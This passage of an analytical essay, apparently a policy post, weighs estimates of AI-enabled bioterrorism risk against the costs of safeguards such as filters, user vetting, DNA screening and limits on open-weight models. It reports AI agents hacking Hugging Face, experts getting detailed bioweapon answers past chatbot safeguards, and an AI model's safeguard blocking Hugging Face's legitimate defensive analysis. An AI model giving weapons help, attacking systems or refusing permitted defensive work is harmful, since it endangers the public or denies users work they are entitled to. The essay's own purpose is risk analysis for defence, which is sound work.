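The institute then asked the forecasters to imagine that a repeat of the trial with 2026 models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the forecast risk slightly more than doubled in a scenario where AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory.

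Part of the explanation is probably that novices account for only some of the risk. The forecast also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by states or trained scientists, none of which depend on help with basic techniques. If novices account for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points and their success rate rises fivefold, their share becomes 0.5 points, the other 0.2 stays the same, and the total is 0.7. The forecasters' answer fits the assumption that a third of the risk comes from novices and rises in proportion to their success rate.

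Other obstacles, such as obtaining materials or escaping notice, don't explain the gap by themselves. If they stop half of all capable novices both before and after the uplift, the number of attacks still rises fivefold. They help explain the gap only if people who need AI for the laboratory work are worse at overcoming them than people who don't. That is plausible, since someone who needs a chatbot for that work may well need help with everything else. Forecasters also saw trial results as less closely linked to outbreaks than to the ability to build a virus.

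In Righetti's scenario, by contrast, AI multiplies the risk sevenfold. The scenario counts only lone attackers and very small groups, so its baseline doesn't include a large amount of risk that AI leaves unchanged, which would lower the ratio. Righetti estimates that a ten-point gain in the laboratory adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, while the institute's forecasters estimate that a twenty-point gain adds 0.4. Righetti's figure is more than four times as high for each point gained.

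Some of this difference comes from definitions. Righetti counts only epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people and uses a harder virus, so ten points there reflect more ability than ten points in Active Site's trial. The scenario also includes help with planning an attack. But if the forecasters are right, Righetti's model probably slightly overestimates how many deaths result from laboratory skill.

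They also doubt that the scenario will happen soon. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. With the internet-only group near 7%, AI would add about four percentage points in 2030. They may be too cautious, however. Forecasters in the institute's earlier study expected AI to match top virologists on a written test later than it did.

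### Novices do much better on written tests

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) examined how novices perform with AI, rather than how a model performs alone. The study, run with the company Scale AI and SecureBio, gave 57 novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had studied science or engineering, could program, and did the longer tasks either with AI or without it, but not both. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

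AI raised the novices' overall accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers rose a little over threefold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with AI, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts did better than the AI-assisted novices on only one of the four tests that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did relative to them.

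AI did not improve scores on one long virology task. Participants scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, and both groups had been given the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding that paper, so providing it removed most of the potential benefit. This fits the idea that AI helps novices most with locating information, but the result is shaky because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

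### Why the scores may not carry over to the bench

Chan and colleagues review both studies and suggest that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The usual explanation is that a chatbot can supply knowledge but not manual skill.

The Active Site participants' own impressions give some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can teach a physical technique better than text can. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less confident that the models were helping, while the participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them.

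The task results don't fit the explanation very well. Growing cells depends heavily on technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, yet AI helped most with this task. More than half of the novices managed it even without AI, which surprised the researchers. Assembling DNA involves a lot of analysis on a computer, which a model should be good at, but the AI group did slightly worse on it. The models often gave wrong answers to the detailed questions this task involved. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

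Bad advice that a novice can't recognise may therefore matter as much as poor manual skill. Experts write the questions in a written test, using technical language and including the relevant facts. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what to ask, and judge whether the reply makes sense. In Zhang and colleagues' study, AI-assisted novices who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. A wrong answer that would lose one mark in a test may waste days in a laboratory, and the novice may never find out which answer was wrong.

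A risk model that treats test scores as chances of success in the lab, as Walsh's did for illustration, will probably overstate what AI adds, perhaps by a lot. If bad advice from AI is a big part of the reason, the error will shrink as AI models make fewer mistakes, which wouldn't happen if the only obstacle were people's lack of hands-on skill.

### Newer models and agents

Participants in the trial used models that are now well over a year old. They got access to GPT-5 only on day 28 and to Claude Opus 4.1 only on day 35. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, but no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published.

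Evidence from such trials will probably always lag behind the newest models. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests.

In other fields, repeating an old test on new models has often changed the result. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which is about AI that does AI research, notes that a test run once describes only the models that took it. In one of its examples, a set of machine-learning competitions, AI's top score rose from 17% to 64% over the sixteen months to February 2026. These scores can't be converted into a laboratory success rate, because the competitions happen entirely on a computer. The increase is a reason to expect that the 5.2% is out of date, but it doesn't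 show by how much.

AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with software tools, could also make up for some of the novice's weaknesses. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests them on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed experts. In one laboratory check, a fairly small OpenAI model wrote instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled the DNA. In a separate project with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 improve a DNA-assembly method over several rounds of laboratory experiments. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems built for biology that make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task close to those their own participants struggled with.

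Each of these demonstrations covers only one stage of the work, and few people acting alone have a laboratory robot, but they suggest that a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. To reach the scenario's ten-point rise on Active Site's tasks, about 17% of the AI group would have to succeed, more than three times the share that succeeded in 2025.

### Participants who got too little out of the models

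A trial measures how well its participants perform with the model, so if they use it badly, the result understates what a more practised user could do with it.

There are signs that participants got less help from the models than they could have. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Many tried to check the models' answers, which is normally a good habit but hurts when the person checking is less likely to be right than the model. In Active Site's study, participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, although the models could interpret images.

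Someone with months of practice, or with a tool that a more skilled person built on top of the model, might close much of this gap. Closing it would improve results on the written tests by up to a factor of two. The gain in laboratory work is uncertain, because neither the participants who used AI most nor those who uploaded more pictures were clearly better at growing cells than those who did so less. METR lists ineffective use of the models as one reason such trials may understate the danger, but says nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate AI's real effect.

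In the same study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of the AI users gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers conclude that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse, which goes too far, because people who didn't mention a refusal may have asked nothing that triggered one. If they are even partly right, though, the risk with mid-2025 refusals was not much lower than the risk without them.

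### Skilled people and organised groups

Novices are the easiest people to recruit for a trial, but they may not be the ones who matter most. Righetti focuses on individuals and very small groups, partly because they are the least able to succeed today and so AI could make the most difference for them.

Trained biologists have less to learn from AI, but they know what to ask and can tell when the answer is wrong. In OpenAI's early experiment with written attack plans, which Walsh later used, the chatbot raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. A modest relative improvement can also add more to the success rate of people who start with a higher one. Righetti assumes that AI would double the success rate of people with laboratory-biology doctorates from 20% to 40%, a gain of twenty percentage points, while a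 tenfold improvement for people without a science degree would add less than one point.

The estimate includes experts who act alone, but the figure for how much AI helps them is a guess, and the Active Site trial provides no evidence about it. METR considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is difficult to define when the work is new, and the research would need closer supervision.

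The estimate excludes organised groups. Righetti's definition leaves out Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Aum spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction and tried several times to make biological agents before it gave up and turned to chemicals. Its failure may show that biological weapons are too difficult even for a rich and determined group to make, but a good AI adviser could help a group like this, which had money, laboratories and patience and lacked only competent advice.

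The estimate leaves out these groups, so it may be only a lower bound, and it is hard to say how far below the total risk it lies. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast for all human-caused outbreaks was 0.3% a year, twice Righetti's baseline of 0.15% for lone attackers. That would make the omitted risk about as large as the included risk before AI has any effect. The comparison is loose because the institute's figure includes accidents and leaves out smaller epidemics.

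The omission also doesn't invalidate the evidence for overstatement. A finding that AI helps novices less than people feared lowers the estimate for novices, and any claim that it helps organised groups more than people feared needs separate evidence.

### Biological design tools

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI helps people build a known virus. It leaves out the possibility that AI, including biological design tools, helps someone find or design a virus more likely to cause an epidemic.

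In the main scenario only about one release in five starts an epidemic, so a better choice of virus could greatly increase expected deaths. When Righetti includes AI help with that choice, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, with a 90% interval from 3,000 to 984,000. This is the largest single addition to the estimate and the one with the weakest evidence. Experts disagree about how dangerous the candidates already in the scientific literature are, and even specialists would find it hard to identify a new one.

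The concern is widespread. Chan and colleagues' list of AI abilities that worry researchers includes predicting how easily a pathogen spreads, and a Belfer Center report argues that AI tools for biology can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to design a weapon. Peppin and colleagues, however, called this threat model speculative in 2024. Righetti proposes a test in which a team of experts attempts such a design with AI and a government-appointed panel judges the result. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and a government that ran one might sensibly keep quiet about it.

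A design is of little use to someone who can't make it, so design tools would have changed almost nothing for the novices in Active Site's trial, about 19 in 20 of whom failed at an easier task. The tools could matter a good deal to a capable group. Design tools and laboratory help also make each other more useful, so if newer models do turn out to be better at guiding people through laboratory work, leaving design tools out of the estimates becomes a bigger mistake.

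### The errors side by side

Except where the table states otherwise, "overstates" and "understates" refer to an estimate of what AI adds to the risk.

| Source of error | Direction | Likely size |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that mid-2025 models had already produced the scenario's ten-point rise | Overstates | Large. With the trial's central figure, AI adds about 640 deaths a year instead of 12,000 |
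| Treating written scores as success at the bench | Overstates | Accuracy rose about threefold on computer-based tasks. Success at the core laboratory tasks rose about 1.3 times, and perhaps not at all |
| Assuming that all outbreak risk rises in step with novices' skill | Overstates | About twofold, since forecasters linked a fivefold uplift to a little over twice the risk |
| Relying on a trial of 2025 models | Understates | Unknown. No published laboratory trial covers 2026 models |
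| Participants who use the models poorly | Understates | Up to about twofold on written tests, unknown at the bench |
| Guessing how much AI helps experts who act alone | Either | Unknown. No comparable laboratory trial has tested them |
| Leaving out organised groups and states | Understates the total risk | Possibly about twofold before AI, on a loose comparison. AI's effect is unknown |
| Leaving out help with finding or designing a virus | Understates | Between three and four times in Righetti's model, on very weak evidence |

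## Whether an estimate shows which safeguard to choose

If researchers corrected all these errors and agreed that a new model would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, as in Righetti's central scenario, the developer would know how much harm there was to prevent. It would still have to choose between a filter, a vetting scheme and cleaner training data, and might not be able to afford all three.

When deciding where to put safeguards, a developer can sensibly start by looking at where the model adds most to the risk. Supporters of pre-mitigation estimates would have it put the safeguards there, but the same money would often reduce a smaller risk by more.

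### Ranking risks is different from ranking safeguards

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, examines methods that US officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. The methods scored each target by multiplying the chance of an attack, the chance that it succeeds and the harm it would do. Cox argues that defenders can't use such scores to divide a budget well, because the scores measure how much risk there is, not how much of it each dollar would remove.

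An invented example shows the difference. A developer has $1 billion to spend, and its model adds risk in two ways.

| How the model adds risk (invented figures) | Added deaths a year | Share that $1 billion would remove | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching people in the laboratory | 9,000 | 5% | 450 |
| Helping people design a virus | 3,000 | 60% | 1,800 |

Laboratory coaching is three times as dangerous as design help, yet the developer saves four times as many lives by spending the money on safeguards for design. This could be because a filter misses most of the dangerous laboratory questions, which look just like those of honest students, while only a few specialists use the design features and the developer can check who they are. A pre-mitigation estimate supplies only the first column of numbers, because the other two depend on the safeguards.

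An estimate broken down by type of attacker can narrow the choice a bit more. With Righetti's rounded inputs, science and engineering graduates account for about two-thirds of the deaths that AI adds, people without such degrees for a fifth, and laboratory biologists with doctorates for an eighth. A vetting scheme that admitted every biologist with a doctorate and nobody else could therefore prevent at most about 10,500 of the 12,000 added deaths. That maximum is high enough to make vetting worth investigating, and the developer couldn't have calculated it from the total number of added deaths alone.

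The breakdown depends on the willingness rates, which are the weakest part of the model. If biologists with doctorates were ten times as willing to attack as Righetti assumes, a rate near the top of the credible interval, they would account for almost 60% of the added deaths. The same vetting scheme would then leave most of the risk in place.

Attackers' choices can also reverse a ranking of safeguards. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical attacker with two possible plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which reduces its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which reduces each plan's death toll to 200,000.

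Plan B is the greater risk, and if the attacker knows no more than the defender does, the defender should concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and will try A if it won't. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. What the attacker can find out decides the matter, and the risk formula has no term for it. (A capable chatbot may well make that sort of research easier.)

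Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. By their figures, the worst case for defending only B is an attacker who can investigate both plans, with an expected loss of 342,000 lives. If the defender lightly defends both, the loss is never more than 144,000.

Neither work argues for giving up on calculation. Cox suggests that defenders predict how an attacker would respond to each defence, then choose the one with the best result. This method requires more numbers than a risk score does, including several that nobody has for bioterrorism.

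### How wrong can the estimate be?

Whether one particular safeguard is worth its price is an easier question. A rough estimate can be enough to answer it, as with the invented company whose filter was worth having if the model added at least 267 deaths a year. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses, a safeguard is worth having if:

added deaths a year × share prevented × $8.75 million > yearly cost

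A safeguard that halves the added risk and costs $1 billion a year breaks even if the model would otherwise add about 230 deaths a year. (The costs in this calculation are invented.) The developer should therefore adopt the safeguard even if Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths a year is 50 times too high.

If the same protection costs $50 billion a year, the break-even point is about 11,400 deaths. That is only 5% below Righetti's figure, and Righetti's interval covers more than two orders of magnitude, so the decision now depends on a number that is far too uncertain to settle it.

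| Estimate of added deaths a year | Value of halving them | Worth $1 billion? | Worth $10 billion? | Worth $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 (Active Site's central result in Righetti's model) | $2.8 billion | Yes | No | No |
| 6,000 (medians of Righetti's reviewers) | $26 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| 12,000 (Righetti's central scenario) | $52.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| 50,000 (adding help with finding or designing a virus) | $219 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |

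The calculation counts only deaths. Illness and economic damage would raise the value of every safeguard in the table and lower the break-even points.

A developer that is uncertain about the danger can therefore adopt cheap safeguards without waiting for better estimates of it, but it has to know roughly how well the safeguards work. If the $1 billion safeguard prevents 2% of the added deaths instead of half, its break-even point rises from 230 added deaths to about 5,700. Overestimating a safeguard's effectiveness by a factor of 25 distorts the calculation as much as overestimating the danger by the same factor.

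The estimate can also affect how strict a safeguard should be. Suppose a light filter prevents half of the added deaths for $1 billion a year, and a strict one prevents 90% for $21 billion because it blocks far more legitimate research. The strict filter is worth the extra $20 billion only if the model would add more than about 5,700 deaths. The developer should therefore choose the strict filter on Righetti's central estimate, but the light one on the figure derived from Active Site's trial. If the two filters cost the same, the strict one would be better at any level of risk.

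### Counting the same lives twice

Most developers use several safeguards at once, and measuring each one against a pre-mitigation estimate can easily overstate its contribution. Suppose the estimate is 12,000 added deaths, and two independent safeguards would each remove 80% of the added risk. Each appears to save 9,600 lives, for a total of 19,200, which is more than the 12,000 deaths expected without any safeguards.

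With one safeguard in place, the model adds only 2,400 deaths. Adding the other prevents 80% of those, or 1,920. Together the two safeguards prevent 11,520 deaths and leave 480.

At $8.75 million each, 9,600 lives are worth $84 billion and 1,920 are worth about $17 billion. A $20 billion safeguard would be a very good purchase for a developer with no other protection but a poor one for a developer that already had the other safeguard.

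The right starting point for judging a safeguard is the risk with every other safeguard in place and that one absent. Righetti's estimate gives that risk only for a developer that hasn't added any safeguards yet. Even with the right starting point, a developer has to review its safeguards one at a time. If each safeguard costs $20 billion, one manager could correctly find that the filter isn't worth keeping while vetting is in place, and another could correctly find the same about vetting while the filter is in place. If both managers removed the safeguard they reviewed, the model would add 12,000 deaths a year instead of 480.

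The figure of 1,920 also depends on the safeguards failing independently. If the people who get past the filter are the most skilled ones, who also find it easiest to pass a background check, the second safeguard might save hardly anyone. It could save nearly all of the remaining 2,400 if it works best on the people the filter misses. Cox similarly argues that the components of the risk-score formula may be correlated and that analysts can't simply add up the risks it produces.

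In Righetti's model, raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to attack to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both takes the total above 100,000. A safeguard that reversed either change would appear to prevent at least two-thirds of those deaths, so if two safeguards, one for each change, were studied separately, the estimates of deaths prevented would again add up to more than the total.

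A developer can avoid some of this by evaluating similar measures as a package. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), for example, combines five measures in a single recommendation that includes techniques for removing information. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts likewise give the value of a package without giving the value of each measure in it.

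### What is known about how well safeguards work

The percentages in these examples are hypothetical, and the examples are less useful because nobody has measured the real ones. Righetti says classifiers, data filtering and structured access can substantially reduce the risk while preserving most of the benefit, but gives no figure for any of them. Much of the other evidence consists of individual successes and failures, which don't show how often a safeguard would stop an attacker.

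Blocking requests sometimes fails. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, describes biosecurity experts who obtained detailed and alarming answers from several chatbots. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said one company added safeguards after his tests, but he thought them insufficient. Another expert compared existing protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

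These experts were looking for failures and knew what to ask, so their success is a poor guide to how often a novice would get past the filters. The companies' reply doesn't show that the filters work either. If the reply is right, the answers would do little harm even if no filter blocked them, so blocking them would save few lives.

The filter burdens users by mistakenly blocking honest ones. If, hypothetically, one user in a million is malicious and the filter wrongly blocks one honest user in 100, it blocks about 10,000 honest users for each malicious user. Whenever attackers are rare, the number of honest users blocked for each attacker will be large. A developer that halved its false alarms would almost halve the burden on users without changing the danger.

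A case in cybersecurity shows that such mistakes can hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with closed models. Safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

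Filtering the training data withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including vetted virologists, unless the developer also trains a fuller version for them. One way to limit this harm is to control who receives the most sensitive data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the research organisation RAND, says that drug companies already keep much of their data private. She is more concerned about open data and tools from universities and research institutes, and proposes tiers of access that reserve the most easily misused datasets for legitimate scientists. Axios notes that restricting public data risks slowing scientific progress.

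Vetting users lets a developer keep abilities it would otherwise have to remove. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios reports that the company still keeps protein design and other research abilities in its most capable model out of general use. That restriction hinders biologists who can't get approval or have to wait for it. Guerra cites human genome data as a precedent for managed access that protects privacy and security without shutting out legitimate researchers. The precedent is encouraging, but misuse of genome data can't start an epidemic, so a vetting system for biology-capable models would have to be much harder to fool.

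Developers could also make users' work easier to trace. Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, propose a tamper-evident record of how someone produced a genetic design, which a DNA supplier could check before making the DNA. They consider the technology mature. The harder problems are that no institution exists to run the shared system, few organisations could review the records, and the burden would fall unevenly across the research community. A large drug company could presumably handle the paperwork more easily than a small university laboratory.

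Many DNA suppliers in the main industry consortium sort orders into green, yellow and red, according to Big Think. It cites a 2015 finding that about 5% of orders to consortium members matched something of concern. If that figure, now more than a decade old, is still roughly right, staff have to review about one order in 20, nearly all from legitimate customers. Delays matter to those customers. Commercially made DNA has helped put some patients' cancers into remission, according to IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* (2026).

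Screening also has gaps. The Belfer Center notes that existing US rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind all private suppliers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* says that fixed lists of dangerous sequences won't be enough once people can easily design new organisms, although today's AI is still well short of making that possible. A list could still be quite effective against a novice trying to build a known virus.

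A binding rule for every supplier might be a better choice than another filter on a model that already has several, because the rule would also stop people who never used that model. There is too little evidence to say how many deaths it would prevent. Testing the rule's effect would probably help a developer or government choose a safeguard more than another estimate of the total danger would.

### RAND's layered strategy

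RAND (2026) starts from the assumption that no single safeguard will be enough. Guerra's team published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* in August 2026. It proposes nine measures that would obstruct an attacker at different points:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed-access programmes for sensitive systems.
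- One expands the screening of customers and of the materials that an attacker would need.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks.

The researchers started with attackers instead of a death toll. They compared what different types of attacker could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon, and examined where each measure would slow attackers down, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. They focused on events at least ten times the scale of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to a RAND (2026) podcast. Righetti's estimate, by comparison, includes epidemics that kill as few as 10,000 people.

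The choice of defence depends on the attacker. According to RAND, cutting off information or materials may stop an individual with few resources. A state or a well-funded group can often get around such barriers, so a more promising defence is to persuade it that an attack would not be worthwhile or that investigators would identify it as the attacker.

Anyone who chose safeguards from Righetti's estimate alone would undervalue attribution and deterrence, because the estimate leaves out states and organised groups. Choosing safeguards from any estimate risks directing money towards those that work on the attackers it counts. Righetti presents the estimate as covering one narrow threat, so this would be the user's mistake, though an easy one to make.

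Assessing monitoring proposals one company at a time can understate their value, which is the opposite problem to double counting. Someone who spreads the work across several AI models and suppliers may leave signs that look harmless to each company but would be alarming if seen together. A company may therefore be right that its own monitoring would achieve very little alone, even though a combined system could be valuable. RAND concludes that no single company, agency or country can build the shared infrastructure such a system requires.

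RAND's reasoning fits Brown and Cox's advice to spread defences when the attacker's options are uncertain. But not every extra layer is worth adding. Two layers that stop the same people reduce risk much less than you would expect from their separate results, so a developer should prefer layers that fail for different reasons. For instance, vetting and request filters both fail if an attacker switches to another company's model, but DNA screening may still work.

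A government that can fund only three of the nine measures also needs to know how much each would achieve for its cost. Work on this seems to be at an early stage. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes a workshop in May 2026 at which 15 experts tried to turn an earlier list of measures into practical plans. Their task included working out how to measure success, what resources each measure would need and what trade-offs it would involve.

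RAND has a reasonable argument for acting before those answers are complete. Some of the measures will take years to build and test, so a government that waits until the danger is undeniable will be without them for a while. Several would also lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone. A calculation of one country's or company's costs and benefits for a single year would leave out both the delay and the need for other countries to act.

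### Open-weight models

Developers have fewer safeguards to choose from if they publish a model's weights. RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found that their built-in safeguards do not reliably last once other people can modify the models, as Guerra explains in a RAND interview.

Zhang points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that no developer can monitor or withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. The risk that remains after safeguards therefore stays close to the pre-mitigation risk. Suppose a model's refusals would stop 80% of the attackers who left them in place, but nine in ten attackers use a version without refusals. The refusals then prevent 8% of the 12,000 added deaths, or 960, and the model still adds 11,040.

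Most biological design tools lack safeguards in the first place, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

A pre-mitigation estimate is more directly useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer's main decision is whether to release it at all. If nothing comparable is available, withholding the model prevents nearly all of the deaths it would add. Preventing those deaths is worth about $105 billion a year on Righetti's central figure and $5.6 billion a year on the figure derived from Active Site's trial. Someone who expects open release to bring $50 billion a year in benefits (an invented figure) should oppose it on the higher estimate and support it on the lower one. The developer also can't start cautiously and correct a mistake later.

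Open-weight models have real benefits, although nobody has a good estimate of their size. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says these models have enabled breakthrough research and given more people access to powerful tools. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies accepted that the risks were "real and distinct" but argued that open models also help defenders find and fix weaknesses. That argument is stronger in cybersecurity, where a defender can repair software in days, than in biology, where a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

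Developers often release these models without the tests needed for an estimate. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Most families met none of the four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and only one met all four.

### What open release does to safeguards on closed models

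Once an open model is about as capable as a closed one, an attacker whom the closed model refuses can use the open one. Zhang cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. The gap on biology can be narrower. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, and the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge.

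Safeguards on closed models therefore help for only a limited time. Suppose the $1 billion safeguard that halves the added risk would prevent 6,000 deaths a year, and an equally capable open model appears after nine months. By then the safeguard would have prevented about 4,500 deaths, or fewer if some attackers waited for the open model.

After that, its value depends on how many attackers keep using the closed model, perhaps because it is more convenient or because they don't know about the alternative. To go on justifying $1 billion a year, the safeguard has to prevent about 115 deaths a year. On Righetti's estimate it would do so if only 2% of the danger came from attackers who didn't switch. On the figure derived from Active Site's trial, the share would have to be 36%. A cheap filter could therefore stay worthwhile long after an open rival appeared, while an expensive one probably would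 not. (This is the calculation behind the marginal-risk clauses in company policies, and it has the same weakness when every company reasons alone.)

In an online forum discussion, one contributor guessed that releasing open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if nobody released such models openly and closed models had good safeguards. By this guess, a general ban on open release combined with strong safeguards might save that many lives, but a single developer that withheld its own model could not expect to.

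Another contributor asked whether any model supported the figure, and calculated that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, or about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. An extra 100,000 deaths would increase that by about 4%, and the contributor had little idea whether this was too high or too low. The first contributor replied that more formal estimates based on expert surveys existed but were probably not public yet.

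The comparison is a weak test of the guess, though it shows that the guess isn't absurd. A few natural pandemics, especially the 1918 influenza, dominate the historical average, and we can't learn from them how many people would misuse an AI model. Righetti's method is a better check. If a deliberate epidemic kills 2.5 million people, as Righetti assumes, 100,000 deaths a year means an extra epidemic about every 25 years. That would add about 4 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, compared with the 0.9 points that AI adds in Righetti's central scenario. The guess is about eight times Righetti's 12,000 added deaths but within Righetti's range of uncertainty. It is a reason to take open release seriously, but a poor basis for setting a penalty or a budget.

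The historical average is more useful for judging the last part of RAND's strategy, early warning and rapid response. These measures work against natural epidemics as well as deliberate ones, regardless of which AI model an attacker used. If they reduced average epidemic deaths by 1%, they would save about 24,000 lives a year, twice the number of deaths AI adds in Righetti's central scenario. They might therefore be worth paying for even if the danger from AI were negligible.
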